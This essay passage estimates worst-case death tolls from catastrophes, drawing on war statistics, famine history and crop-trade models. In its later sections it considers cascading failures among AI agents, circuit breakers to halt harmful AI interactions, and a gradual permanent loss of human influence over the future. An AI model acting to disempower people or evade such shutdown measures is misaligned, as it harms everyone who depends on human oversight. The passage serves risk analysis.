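War researchers have worked on this problem with far more data. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected data on 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including some mass killings by dictatorships. After adjusting the death tolls to the world population of 2015, they found a tail so heavy that the average death toll of a war appeared to be infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist.

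They solved the problem by stretching the scale. If $H$ is the world's population, $L$ is the smallest conflict they count and $y$ is the number of deaths, the stretched number is

$$z=L-H\ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right).$$

This hardly changes the figure for any war that has happened. With 7.2 billion people in the world, a war that killed half of them would count as about 5 billion deaths, and one that killed everybody would count as infinitely many. Cirillo and Taleb could then fit an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched numbers and convert the result back.

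For conflicts with at least 145,000 adjusted deaths, the recorded average was 18 million deaths, about half the estimated true average of 37 million. The recorded average is too low because it leaves out rare wars that are possible but haven't happened. The worst conflict in the data, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed an estimated 19% of humanity, but the only upper bound the analysis uses is the whole population of the world.

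Their estimates imply an even heavier tail than the example above. They report a shape parameter of about 1.5, and the exponent $\alpha$ is its reciprocal, about 0.67.

| Size of a new record | Probability if $\alpha=1.5$ | Probability if $\alpha=0.67$ |
|---|---|---|
| At least twice the old one | 35% | 63% |
| At least 5 times | 9% | 34% |
| At least 10 times | 3% | 21% |

The First World War killed about 15 million people by a middle estimate, and the Second killed 73 million. If someone had used the first death toll as the upper limit for a modern war, their limit would have been too low by a factor of nearly five.

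Cirillo and Taleb also checked whether the wars behave like exchangeable events. Among $n$ such events, the expected number of records, counting the first event, is $1+1/2+\dots+1/n$. For 565 events that is about seven, most of them early. The war data roughly follow this pattern.

In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), the economist Michael Spagat objects that Cirillo and Taleb assume one unchanging process has governed war for two thousand years, from Roman infantry to nuclear weapons. He also objects that they let only new data on wars count against that assumption. If the danger of a huge war had dropped in 1945 from one a century to one every five centuries, such data would take hundreds of years to reveal it. Spagat would also consider the spread of democracy and trade, as the psychologist Steven Pinker does when he argues that violence has declined.

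Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, calls the apparent drop in violence after 1945 an optical illusion. Almost any period looks peaceful if the count starts just after an extreme war. Pinker places the turning point at 1945 and says that wars between great powers had become steadily more destructive since 1500. So on his account, for more than four centuries, the worst such war to date was a poor guide to how destructive later ones could be.

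Spagat's objection seems right, and it also applies to famines. Railways, newspapers and food aid have changed what happens after a bad harvest, so old famines may make today's danger look greater than it is. But if the world has changed, past death tolls can't set an upper limit on future ones. AI agents are another such change, and they could make crises milder or worse.

### If every region failed at once

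Past famines were local, and other regions could send food because harvests rarely fail everywhere at once. Bengal could have received wheat from Australia, and Cape Verde did receive foreign grain. In Jehn and colleagues' crop data, world production fell more than 5% below trend only once in 63 years, while a shock of that size hit some continent every 1.8 years on average. The average country's worst harvest was 29% below trend, and Botswana's was 80% below.

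A failure in all regions at once would leave nobody outside to send food. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues modelled two such disasters in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), using trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans in 2022. In one, smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan dims the sun. Most countries lose 50 to 100% of their imports of these crops, and Australia remains the only major wheat exporter. In the other, the world loses its electricity grids and therefore its supplies of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Most countries lose 25 to 50% of their imports.

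The loss of infrastructure is a closer match for a failure among AI agents than a loss of sunlight, because agents might run power grids and fertiliser plants. Jehn and colleagues list possible triggers that include coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic that keeps people away from essential work. They don't model a failure among AI agents, and they estimate lost trade rather than deaths.

Their model probably understates how much trade would fall, because it assumes that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest. For example, a country might harvest 130 units of wheat, eat 100 and export 30. If the harvest fell by 20%, to 104, the model would have the country export 24 and keep 80. A government that fed its own people first would export only 4. Export bans could then spread, as they did in 2008. Rice is especially prone to such cascades, according to *International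 crop trade networks* (2019), which examined trade between 176 countries over 21 years.

About two thirds of countries import more food than they export, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*. Many of them could run short even if the world still had enough. No crisis in the table left most of the world needing help at the same time, so the table's death shares can't show how deadly that would be.

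### Why the toll could be much smaller

The world also has far more food to spare than Bengal had. Its food stocks would last just under a year if all production stopped, though only about six months in Africa and parts of Asia. People directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, and much of the rest feeds animals. If the harvest fell by 30%, what remained would still contain more calories than people now eat directly from crops. But people would have to give up most of their meat and milk, and somebody would have to get the grain to those who couldn't pay for it.

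Rich countries could cope with even larger losses. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how the United States could feed itself without trade if it could no longer grow any plants outdoors. Large reserves would give it time to produce food in other ways, and American industry is varied enough that most of it might keep running. But this scenario assumes undamaged infrastructure, and a failure among AI agents might damage it.

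An accidental failure may also be easier to stop than a war or a blight. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that harmful interactions between AI systems stop once someone breaks the connections between them. He recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Since a drastic shutdown could itself interrupt deliveries of food and medicine, he wants governments to make food supplies more robust beforehand.

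Wealth and the capacity to provide relief help only if governments use them. In the 1840s Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, one of the richest states in the world. In July 1847 government soup kitchens in Ireland fed about three million people a day. The government closed them by the autumn and left relief to local taxpayers, and people kept dying for years.

### From mass death to extinction

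Since history sets no upper bound, logically only human extinction limits the worst case. But extinction is a much stronger claim than mass death, and it needs its own explanation. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. People live in widely scattered places, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure.

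To cause extinction, an AI failure would have to do real damage, the damage would have to spread, and attempts to stop it would have to fail. Whatever would normally let some people survive would then have to fail too. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't establish the next. For instance, a cascade of failed food deliveries would explain hunger in cities but not the death of a farmer who eats his own crop.

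Hunger alone would be very unlikely to kill everyone. A famine eases for the survivors as others die, as long as some food production continues. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues cite an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could cut world crop yields by up to 90% in the worst year. Even the remaining tenth could keep hundreds of millions of people alive if it reached them. For everyone to die, something else, such as an engineered disease, would have to kill the survivors.

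Sienicki and Sienicki count two other outcomes as existential, meaning that they permanently destroy or drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. One is a collapse of civilisation from which people can never recover. The other is a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If $C$ is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, $E$ is any of the three existential outcomes and $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all of them after such a catastrophe, the total risk is

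$$P(E)=P(C)(1-Q)+P(E\text{ without }C).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and $Q$ is 99%. The first term is then 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither number. They also caution that failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, so even a collapse that lasted for generations might not be permanent.

The second term covers outcomes that involve no sudden disaster, such as the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People might keep enough to eat and live as long as they do now while losing all real influence over how the world is run. There might then be no excess deaths, so the death tolls from Ireland, Bengal and Russia can't set an upper limit on this kind of harm.
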